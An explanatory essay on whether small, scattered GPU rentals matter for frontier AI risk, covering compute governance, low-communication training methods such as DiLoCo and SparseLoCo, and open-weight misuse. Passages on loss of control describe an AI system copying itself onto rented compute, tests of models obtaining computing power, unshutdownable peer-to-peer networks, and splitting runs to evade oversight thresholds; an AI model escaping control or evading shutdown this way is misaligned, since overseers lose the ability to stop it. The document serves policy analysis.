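# Does scattered, small-scale GPU capacity matter for frontier AI risk?

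## Frontier training, scattered GPUs and the risks at issue

Developers train the most capable AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which work together for weeks or months at a few very large sites. Anyone with a payment card can rent the same kinds of chip in much smaller amounts. "Scattered capacity" means these small lots, from one server to a few hundred chips, spread across many sites and owners without fast links between the sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains that work on AI governance has relied on the large sites because they are easy to detect and few organisations own them. Whether scattered capacity also matters for severe risks depends on what people can do with it, which depends on how the hardware works.

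### Chips, operations and the stages of a model's life

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. This suits neural networks, which consist of layers of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Passing data through a layer mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. A FLOP is one of these arithmetic operations. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

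Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia GPU. The research institute Epoch AI uses this unit to track large data centres. Its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) gives one site 818,000 H100-equivalents and a peak of 1.62×10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, or about 2×10¹⁵ per H100. Real training runs achieve much less than peak speed, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes 30%.

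*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, developers train the model on a very large body of text, images or sound, adjusting its parameters until it has learned general patterns. This stage needs the most chips, and all of them must keep exchanging results. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images, which takes far less computation. A small enough fine-tuning job fits inside one server and needs no outside connection while it runs.

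Reinforcement learning is another kind of training, in which the model attempts a task and is rewarded for good attempts. Much of the work is producing these attempts, which separate machines can do independently if they periodically receive updated parameters. Epoch AI therefore considers this work easier to distribute than pre-training. Inference means running a trained model to get output. Different customers' questions are unrelated, so servers that each hold a copy of the model can answer them without communicating with each other.

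A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), with two to pass the token forward through the network and four to work out the corrections. Inference takes only the first two. For a model with 405 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 1,000-token answer takes about 8×10¹⁴ operations, which is less than half a second of one H100's peak output. Pre-training that model occupied around 16,000 GPUs for about two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

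### Why GPUs in one run must exchange data

Each training step takes a batch of data, measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the error. The step ends by updating all the parameters. When thousands of GPUs train the same model, each has only part of the information a step requires. If they never exchanged results, they would end up with thousands of different, badly trained models. How much they have to exchange, and how often, depends on how the engineers divide the work.

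In data parallelism, every group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. The groups work independently until the end of the step, then average their gradients so every copy gets the same update. This exchange happens once per step, but it is large because a gradient contains one number for every parameter.

Data parallelism alone does not help when the model is too big for one chip. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a few consecutive layers, and each GPU passes its output to the next. The messages are smaller than a full gradient, but one has to cross every boundary between GPUs. A naive pipeline also leaves all but one of the GPUs idle at any moment, and engineers reduce this idle time by splitting the batch into smaller pieces that follow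 one another through the pipeline.

Tensor parallelism splits individual multiplications across several GPUs, so that each computes part of the same layer. The GPUs have to combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications, which is more often than they communicate under any other method. Epoch AI notes that developers use it only over very fast links such as NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs in the same server or rack. Some models consist of many specialised blocks, or "experts", which engineers can also place on different GPUs, but the GPUs must then exchange data in every layer. Large runs combine the methods. The training of Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 GPUs (64 × 8 × 8).

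The links available for these exchanges differ enormously in speed. Kryś and colleagues found start-ups pre-training models of up to roughly 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient of a 10-billion-parameter model is 20 gigabytes. The table shows how long one transfer of that gradient takes over each link, ignoring delays and overheads. The server speed is half of Nvidia's rating of 900 gigabytes per second for an H100's NVLink, because that rating counts both directions. The data-centre and office speeds are Epoch AI's, and the household speed is an assumption for illustration.

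| Link | Speed in one direction | Time to send 20 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a server (NVLink, per H100) | 3,600 gigabits per second | 0.04 seconds |
| Inside a data centre (one network port) | 400 gigabits per second | 0.4 seconds |
| Office line | 10 gigabits per second | 16 seconds |
| Household upload | 0.1 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |

In a run of 100,000 steps with a 27-minute transfer at each step, the transfers alone would take five years. Low-communication training reduces this time by having each machine train independently for many steps before the machines exchange compressed data.

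Compression does not reduce latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives. In Epoch AI's example of a tensor-parallel model with 120 layers, each layer needs two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a single training step involves 480 exchanges in sequence. At 9 microseconds each, a plausible figure inside a data centre, the delays add up to about 4 milliseconds. On an office line with a latency of 100 milliseconds, they would add up to 48 seconds per step, not counting the time to send the data. People who train over the internet therefore keep tensor parallelism inside each server and send only the less frequent kinds of message over the slow line.

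### From one server to the largest site

The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's leading models, was introduced in 2017, and eight GPUs were enough to train the original in 12 hours. An eight-GPU server is still a standard unit of rental, and one with H100s has a peak speed of about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations per second.

Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, is at the other end of the scale. Epoch AI ranks it first in the world on both of its measures, with 1,246 megawatts of power for computing hardware and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Its lead in power is recent, as the November edition of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana ahead, with 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company filings,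 and expects about 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

A worked example shows how far apart the two ends are. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP as 100 times larger than that of Grok 4, the largest training run up to that point, which puts Grok 4 at about 5×10²⁶. At 30% of peak speed:

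- one server with eight H100s would need about 3,300 years;
- a lot of 300 H100s, near the upper end of scattered capacity, would need almost 90 years;
- the whole of Colossus 2 would need about a week.

The last figure is a best case for Colossus 2, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three companies that use the site (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor), and it may not all be used for one run. Even so, nobody will train a frontier model from scratch on a single small lot. Scattered capacity can matter for making such models only if someone joins a very large number of lots together.

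### Who rents out small lots

Besides the giant general-purpose clouds, three kinds of business offer GPUs in small amounts. One kind is the neocloud, a newer cloud firm that specialises in GPUs. Neoclouds can be large. Epoch AI's site records show that CoreWeave, a prominent neocloud, expanded its data centre in Denton, Texas, from 7,800 H100-equivalents in May 2025 to about 130,000 in February 2026. Capacity is "scattered" when it comes in small lots with no fast link between them, so large firms can sell it too.

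Brokers sell access to machines that belong to others. Shadeform, for example, built a single storefront for the servers of many cloud firms. Peer marketplaces such as Vast.ai let owners, from professional data centres to individuals with a few graphics cards, list their own hardware. A customer of either may deal with one intermediary while the work runs on several owners' machines.

The best public count misses much of this hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its database covered 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. The database mostly includes sites planned for roughly 100 megawatts or more, whereas a few hundred H100s draw less than one megawatt. Epoch AI cautions that smaller data centres are harder to find and may add up to a significant amount.

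### Three arrangements under one name

Writers use "distributed" and "decentralised" training to describe several different arrangements, and they disagree about which term fits which. Kryś and colleagues propose "distributed" for a run that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for a run on computers that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for the first arrangement.

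Training that links one company's own large data centres is better called multi-site training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Companies do this because a few hundred megawatts of electricity in each of several places is easier to find than several thousand in one. The links are far faster than ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run joins 23 sites with 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre, and each connection carries 6 million gigabits per second, or 600,000 times the office line in the table. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. This arrangement is large and visible, and evidence that it works is of little use for judging what rented servers could do, even though Nvidia has tested it with a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres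 apart.

Volunteers who pool their machines, by contrast, have ordinary internet connections and may drop out at any moment. Kryś and colleagues cite Folding@home, a scientific computing project that gathered some 280,000 GPUs at its peak, as a precedent for the possible scale, but they warn that its workload was very unlike AI training. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect have since trained language models on contributed machines, and INTELLECT-1 is the best-known example. None had entirely eliminated central coordination by 2025, although that is the stated goal. A project that recruits strangers also has trouble keeping its purpose secret.

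A customer who rents many small lots of GPUs has a single coordinator, as in multi-site training, who decides what to train and can keep quiet about it, but the lots sit with different providers and are connected only by slow links, as in a volunteer pool. Kryś and colleagues discuss this case as "compute structuring", which means dividing a run among cloud providers so that no part of it triggers the legal duties attached to large runs. They think low-communication methods have made this much more feasible, but are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. This is probably the arrangement to watch most closely, because it combines secrecy with central control. It also has the least direct evidence, since the published demonstrations come from companies with fibre links or from open projects with volunteers.

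### The risks at issue

"Frontier AI risk" means the risk of severe harm from the most capable general models. Bengio and colleagues cover harms ranging from fraud to effects on employment. Two of their categories are most relevant to the debate about computing power.

The first risk is misuse, chiefly for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they conclude that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence on biology is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make a biological weapon. It remains hard to assess how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would stop those novices.

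The other risk is loss of control, a term Bengio and colleagues use for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system capable of undermining control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas.

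Both kinds of harm can come about by two routes, and small lots of GPUs matter differently in each. First, someone might make a new frontier model without safeguards and out of regulators' view. That requires pre-training on an enormous scale, so small lots matter here only if many of them can work together despite their slow links. Second, someone might use a model that already exists. A closed model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor requests and refuse them. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can run it on rented hardware without such monitoring and fine-tune it to remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall the weights after release. Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same effect, though they knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

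The 3,300-year figure doesn't apply to this second route, because someone else has already done the pre-training. The hardware a user needs depends on the size of the model and how much output they want. One server may be enough for a single attacker running a modest model, but Kryś and colleagues stress that running a model at scale still takes specialised hardware, most of which is in large clusters.

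Small rentals also feature in loss-of-control scenarios, since an AI system that copied itself out of its developer's reach would need somewhere to run. Bengio and colleagues cite tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which two models did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power. Models did less well on other steps towards self-replication and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to open a cloud account.

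## Four answers and the strongest case for each

People commonly give four answers to this question. Some hold that only large clusters matter. Others expect people to combine scattered GPUs for a large training run. Still others think a training run is unnecessary, because a small lot of GPUs is enough to alter or run a finished model. People who build networks of scattered GPUs argue that these networks reduce a different danger, the concentration of power over AI in a few firms and states. Some of this reasoning comes from related debates about multi-site training and open-weight models, and not all of it applies to small rented lots.

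### Only large clusters matter

This answer grew out of work on compute governance, which means using control over computing hardware, or information about it, to steer how people develop and use AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared hardware with the other things a developer needs: data, algorithms and skilled people. They concluded that hardware is the easiest to govern because it has four properties:

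- It is detectable. An AI supercomputer holds tens of thousands of chips and needs a very large building, permits and a power supply measured in tens of megawatts. The largest sites now draw more than a thousand, which makes them easier still to spot.
- It is excludable. The owner of a chip can refuse to let someone use it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed.
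- It is quantifiable. A regulator can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. Nobody can measure a research team's talent so neatly.
- A concentrated supply chain produces it. One company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes.

Sastry and colleagues rated each input on these properties, along with the trained model that comes out at the end:

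| | Hardware | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These properties help only if dangerous models need a lot of hardware. According to Sastry and colleagues, the computing power used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, while the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over two years, the computing used in a frontier training run grew about 16-fold while the price of each operation fell by roughly half. The cost of a run therefore rose about eightfold, an increase few developers can keep up with.

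The argument has four premises:

1. The most dangerous capabilities appear first in the models that take the most computing power to train.
2. Only a handful of firms and states can pay for that much.
3. Governments can find and monitor this handful, because hardware has the four properties above.
4. Nobody can cause severe harm with the models that less hardware can train or run.

Developers now train across several sites, which raises the worry that no single site need stand out. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from the AI news site Transformer, compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier model, even when they combine their sites, and that a government could follow those companies' purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud companies already record how heavily customers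 use their machines and how much traffic they send, so they know who rents a lot. Anyone building in secret would still need several sites too big to hide and a conspicuous construction project to lay the cables between them.

This is convincing for multi-site training but less so for compute structuring, because no provider would see the whole run. Transformer suggests that a government programme could have providers share their records. But Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with this risk. Heim and Pilz's argument may also weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, which is easier to distribute.

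The position depends most on the premise that people cannot do severe harm with less hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, likewise holds that legal thresholds work only if models trainable below them remain non-dangerous.

Sastry and colleagues do not fully accept this premise. They recommend leaving small-scale computing out of compute governance, but largely to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary users, and they say other policies must deal with small models that turn out to be dangerous. They give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Running 16-bit arithmetic at 30% of peak speed, 300 H100s would perform 10²³ operations in about 13 days. Sastry and colleagues imagine a successor, trained on biological data, that could help someone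 identify new pathogens. Such a specialised model would not strictly count as a frontier AI risk, but a small lot of GPUs would have ample computing power to train it.

A related difficulty with general models is that training methods improve, so any fixed level of capability takes less computing power each year. Sastry and colleagues reply that the frontier also advances, and that only a few actors can reach it. That is reassuring if the danger comes from having a better model than everyone else, but much less so if some fixed level of skill is enough to help a novice make a biological weapon, because the computing power needed for that level keeps falling whatever happens at the frontier.

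### Scattered GPUs can add up to a training run

When contributors in several countries finished training INTELLECT-1, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2024) that many AI policy ideas assume large, centralised clusters will define the frontier. People who build decentralised systems agree. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) attributes compute governance's power to the four properties of hardware, then presents decentralised training as a direct attack on the hardware bottleneck.

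Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, a start-up that develops such training networks, made the technical case early, in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024). Long addressed four objections and found "no core technical blocker".

One objection is that internet connections are too slow. Long replied that today's methods do badly over slow links because engineers designed them for the fast links inside data centres. Low-communication training and pipeline parallelism suit slow links better. Wider layers also make a pipeline more efficient, because doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples the computation but only doubles the data sent between machines, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

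Another objection is that consumer devices have too little memory. Long pointed out that one layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes about 2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card, and that engineers already know how to split layers that don't fit.

He had two replies to the complaint that scattered machines will always cost more. The first was that the machines need no cooling plant and can sit wherever power is cheap. More importantly, he thinks the cost of training matters little. Users move to whichever model is best, so an expensive method can pay for itself if it produces the best one.

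The remaining objection is that nobody could ever gather enough machines. Long accepted that volunteers had fallen far short, but answered that people could be paid. He pointed to Bitcoin, which pays people to run computers and whose network was drawing far more electricity than any AI company's cluster at the time. The comparison is weaker than it looks. As Long noted, Bitcoin mining involves none of the arithmetic that training requires, so he had to compare electricity use instead. Mining machines also don't have to exchange large amounts of data as they work.

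Long was more cautious later the same year, in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). He listed five problems a volunteer network must handle: slow connections, models too big for any one machine, machines that come and go, participants who try to sabotage the run, and very different kinds of hardware. No system could yet handle all five together. A customer who rents every machine has an easier job, because they don't need to recruit anyone or guard against saboteurs, and they can choose similar hardware. But they have to pay for all the machines, and someone might notice the rentals.

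Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, describes what this would mean for regulation. Ball already thought it hard to keep a compute threshold in the right place. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more small developers, and regulators have to raise it. But developers also learn to get more out of each operation, so the higher threshold lets through models as capable as the ones that originally worried regulators. Splitting a run across sites adds to the problem. If cloud companies must identify only their largest customers, evaders can work out from the rule how small each piece has to be.

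Ball expects the methods to improve because nearly everyone in AI research would gain from them. Large companies could pool their campuses, universities with a few hundred GPUs each could combine them, and Chinese developers could get more from the chips they have under US export controls. But he did not know whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip, and he thought a network of millions of personal devices unlikely. The incentives he lists also don't all apply to the same arrangement, since a company that pools its own campuses is doing multi-site training.

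The premises here are:

1. Machines with ordinary internet connections can train a large model without losing too much quality.
2. Someone can gather enough of these machines, by renting them or by paying their owners to take part.
3. The run escapes rules that look at one site or one provider at a time.
4. The resulting model is capable enough to cause severe harm.

Gathering enough machines is probably the hardest part. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade. Long cites Bitcoin to argue that they could.

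A model trained on scattered GPUs could be dangerous without reaching the frontier, so falling short of it would not refute the whole argument. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest sceptical position against compute governance, and warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Kryś and colleagues are less worried about small actors overtaking large ones, because the largest companies can quickly adopt any method that helps their smaller rivals and will still own far more GPUs.

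### A finished model needs no large training run

Someone who downloads a finished model can ignore the whole dispute about slow connections. The case for worrying about small lots then goes as follows:

1. Some capable models are beyond their developers' control, because the developers published the weights or someone stole them.
2. A small lot of GPUs is enough to alter such a model, for instance by removing its safeguards.
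3. A small lot is also enough to run copies of it.
4. A few copies are enough to cause severe harm.

Even Sastry and colleagues, who argue for controls on large clusters, accept most of this. They expect some weights to leak or circulate freely, describe researchers removing the safeguards of a Llama 2 chat model with one GPU, and estimate that a single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips. The developer also doesn't see how the model is used afterward. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that a company that hosts models for customers at least knows which ones they use, and could help with some monitoring. A user who runs the model on their own machine gives no host this information, and one who rents a bare server from a general cloud provider may reveal little.

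So the argument rests mainly on whether a few copies are enough to cause harm, which depends on the kind of harm. Sastry and colleagues think some models could do damage disproportionate to the scale of their use. If a model designs a new pathogen in a single session, the design can then spread widely because it is information. A computer virus that copies itself is similar. Other harms grow with the number of copies running. A fraud campaign, or a search for weaknesses across thousands of companies' software, gets further with more copies, and someone has to supply the hardware for all of them.

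Loss of control raises another concern, which Kryś and colleagues call shutdownability. This is the ability to stop a model's training or use if people misuse it or if it turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer shut the model down, because nobody can switch off every copy. Kryś and colleagues nonetheless argue that publishing weights does not give everyone the capability. Running a model at scale still takes large clusters, which few can afford, so authorities have somewhere to intervene.

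That reply works better against one large operator than against many small ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that many small deployments could together use as much computing power as one large one without any of them being big enough to detect. Running the largest models has historically required tightly connected clusters, which are visible, but newer designs that activate only part of the model for each query are making such clusters a less reliable sign of large-scale use.

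A true peer-to-peer network would leave authorities with even less to act on. Its machines would coordinate directly and replace any that dropped out, so there would be no operator for a court to order to stop. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem". According to Kryś and colleagues, developers of decentralised AI recognised the problem as of 2025 but had no clear solution.

### Scattered capacity as a check on concentrated power

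The people building these networks see a danger in leaving AI development to a few large companies. *GPT@home*, from Gensyn, another start-up in the field, describes training costs that shut out all but the biggest companies and raises the possibility that one or two firms could control every leading AI system. Long explicitly aims to break up this oligopoly.

Long doubts that open-weight models are a lasting solution, because a company cannot go on giving away something that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make. He proposes that people who contribute computing power should earn a share in the model. That share would be worthless if anyone could copy the model out of the network and run it more cheaply elsewhere, so the model would be split across many machines, and users would need credentials that contributors hold and can pass on. Long has not specified how to build this. If it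 worked, it would block one route to misuse, since nobody could download the weights and strip out the safeguards on a rented server. It would also be a system that no single party could switch off.

Long concludes that transparency, shared governance and wide access would make frontier risk lower than it is today. Pluralis has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but writers without one share the underlying concern. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could protect individuals and nations from losing economic and political power. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over computing could help powerful companies capture their regulators and help governments suppress dissent.

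The argument needs these premises:

1. Rising training costs leave control of the best models to a few firms and states.
2. This concentration is a severe danger in its own right.
3. Networks of small contributors can offer models good enough to compete.
4. The networks remove more danger than they add.

This argument depends on whether decentralised networks remove more risk than they add. A network whose models lag far behind those of the leading companies does little to counterbalance them, while one whose models come close offers strangers nearly the same capabilities without a company to monitor them. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of decentralised AI, praises a network of millions of devices because nobody can outspend, sanction or seize it. That resilience would protect the network both from an oppressive government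 and from one with good reason to stop it.

Such networks would also leave the chip industry as concentrated as before. They spread ownership of the model, but their members still buy GPUs from the same few manufacturers. Similarly, Kapoor and colleagues think open models are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the firms that supply computing and specialised hardware.

### The marginal-risk test

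To judge whether something adds more danger than it removes, one first has to measure what it adds. Kapoor and colleagues propose a test for open models, based on marginal risk: the extra risk such models bring beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. Kryś and colleagues want researchers to apply it to decentralised AI too. The test has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
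2. Establish how much of this risk exists already.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the new technology adds risk beyond that baseline.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They then applied the steps to two threats. They judged the added risk low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented, because open models let users target particular individuals and many of these models run on ordinary devices. They made the judgment about software in February 2024, well before the competition result that Bengio and colleagues report, and they assumed that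 defenders would keep their better access to the best tools.

For scattered GPUs, the test counts only what renting a server makes possible, which excludes much of what a list of possible harms would include. Renting adds little for someone whose home computer can already run the model, but it may add a great deal for someone who needs a much larger model or hundreds of copies. The baseline should also include closed models, since an attacker who can get past their safeguards with prompts may not need GPUs.

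The test has limits, most of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only threats that someone has thought of, and they left out scenarios in which an AI system takes over. It does not weigh benefits against risks, so it cannot by itself justify spreading power. The result can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. It also finds that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with a baseline.

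### Which answers can be true together

It may be that only large clusters matter for training frontier models, while small lots of GPUs matter a great deal for using them. Sastry and colleagues hold roughly this view. Because nobody can reliably find every small deployment, they want governments to act earlier, during development. Oversight during development does nothing about weights that are already public, and it helps with future models only if it also prevents developers from releasing dangerous weights, or thieves from stealing them.

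The direct conflict is over training. A government that watches only large clusters will miss a frontier model if scattered machines can train one. Heim and Long could agree that scattered machines can train only models like those the leading companies had a few years earlier, and still disagree about whether to worry.

People who want to spread power need scattered training to work, so they make most of the same technical claims as the people who fear it. They could get part of what they want without a training network, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on a small lot of GPUs is already free of the rules that a closed developer sets. That will last as long as companies keep publishing capable weights.

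Some of the disagreement comes down to values, especially how to weigh concentrated power against misuse. Much of the rest depends on five questions of fact:

1. Can machines with slow connections train a large model together, and how much extra computing does this take?
2. How much computing power could one customer or one network gather?
3. What can someone change in an open-weight model with only a few GPUs?
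4. How much can a finished model do on a small amount of hardware, and which harms need more?
5. How far behind the frontier are the models that a small budget can produce or run, and does the delay give enough protection?

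## Training over slow connections and what it costs

Ordinary training would be hopelessly slow over home internet lines. Epoch AI worked out how slow for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on connections of 60 megabits per second:

1. The training data come to 14.8 trillion tokens. At 63 million tokens per batch, the run takes about 235,000 steps.
2. At every step, each machine sends its gradient and receives the combined one. At 32 bits per parameter, the two transfers amount to 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or about 43 trillion bits.
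3. A 60-megabit line needs about 716,000 seconds to carry that much, which is a little over eight days.
4. So 235,000 steps take more than 5,000 years, not counting any time for the computing itself.

In this calculation, engineers can change how often the machines synchronise and how many bits they send each time. They can also keep the chips working while the data travel, because idle chips waste the money spent on them. All of these methods have drawbacks. For example, a model trained with fewer or cruder exchanges may learn less from the same amount of computing.

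### Synchronising less often

Most current methods build on one that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". It treats each group of chips with fast links between them as one worker, and each worker holds a copy of the model, called a replica. A round of training goes as follows:

1. All the workers start from the same parameters, θ.
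2. Each worker trains alone on its own share of the data for H ordinary steps, known as local or inner steps. The replicas drift apart.
3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result, Δ, is called a pseudo-gradient. It has one number per parameter, like a real gradient, but it sums up H steps of learning.
4. The workers exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them. They communicate at no other point in the round.
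5. An outer update applies the average to θ. It uses momentum, a fading sum of past updates, so that the model moves faster in directions on which successive rounds agree. If A is the average and m the momentum, then m ← βm + A and θ ← θ − α(A + βm), where β sets how slowly the past fades and α sets the size of the update.
6. Every worker takes the new θ and begins the next round.

In DiLoCo's main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters with 500 local steps per round. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Ordinary data parallelism with the same data and computing reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. A single worker that took eight times as many steps in a row reached 14.72 but needed eight times as long. Raising the number of local steps per round from 50 to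 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9%.

These models were very small, with at most 400 million parameters. And a 500-fold saving only cuts the 5,000 years to about ten. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated how fast a link would have to be to keep the chips busy half the time. For a 671-billion-parameter model, ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with 300 local steps needed 1.7. A commercial data centre can easily get 1.7 gigabits per second from an internet provider, but that is 28 times the speed of Epoch AI's home line.

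DiLoCo also sends all its traffic in one burst at the end of each round, while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads the traffic out. According to Epoch AI, the workers synchronise different parts of the model at different times, keep training while they do so, and send 4-bit numbers. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, tested the same scheduling idea on a billion-parameter model split into three parts. The largest burst fell from 35 megabytes to 12, with no loss in model quality. The total amount of data stayed the same, so streaming helps only when the connection is fast enough to carry all of it during training.

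### Sending fewer bits

The main contribution of Sarfi and colleagues is a method called SparseLoCo, which keeps DiLoCo's long rounds and compresses what the workers send at the end of them. Sparsification means sending only a few of the numbers in the pseudo-gradient. Quantisation means rounding each of those to one of a few allowed values. Both throw information away, and a third device, error feedback, saves what was left out so that the worker can send it later. For worker r, with θᵣ for its parameters after the local steps and eᵣ for its store of unsent changes, a round ends with four calculations:

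1. Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ
2. sᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ))
3. eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ
4. θ ← θ − α × (the average of sᵣ over all workers)

In the second line, the worker multiplies the old leftovers by β, which is 0.95, and adds its latest change. Top-k selects the k entries with the largest absolute values, Q rounds them, and the worker sends only the result, sᵣ. The third line puts the remainder back in the store. Suppose one parameter's change is 0.2 in every round, which is too small to be selected at first. The stored value grows from 0.2 to 0.39 and then 0.57, until it is large enough to be sent, so small but persistent changes are delayed rather than lost.

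SparseLoCo picks the largest entries separately within each block of 4,096 parameters. The worker has to send each entry's position along with its value, and this keeps the message short because 12 bits are enough for a position within a block (2¹² = 4,096). Each value takes 2 bits, which allow four possibilities.

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a model of 512 million parameters, with eight workers and 15 local steps. Ordinary training reached a loss, the quantity that training reduces, of 2.69. DiLoCo reached 2.76, and SparseLoCo reached 2.70 while sending about 3% of the values. With SparseLoCo, each worker sent 17 megabytes every 15 steps, compared with about a gigabyte every step in ordinary training. Over the whole run, each worker sent 2.8 gigabytes instead of 2.5 terabytes, or nearly 900 times less.

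The method sends less data than DiLoCo yet produces a better model. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the store of unsent changes serves as momentum, since it also accumulates past updates. Some of their other tests support this. Removing the momentum from DiLoCo raised its loss from 2.760 to 2.868. When each worker instead kept its own momentum and deleted the largest 25% of its entries after every round, the loss was 2.761, almost the same as the original. Adding sparsification to DiLoCo without removing its momentum worked badly.

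### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI, the company behind SparseLoCo, then used it to train a far larger model over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant, or peer, was expected to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are newer and faster than the H100. Peers trained alone for 30 steps, then sent 64 of every 4,096 values in a message 146 times smaller than a full 32-bit gradient.

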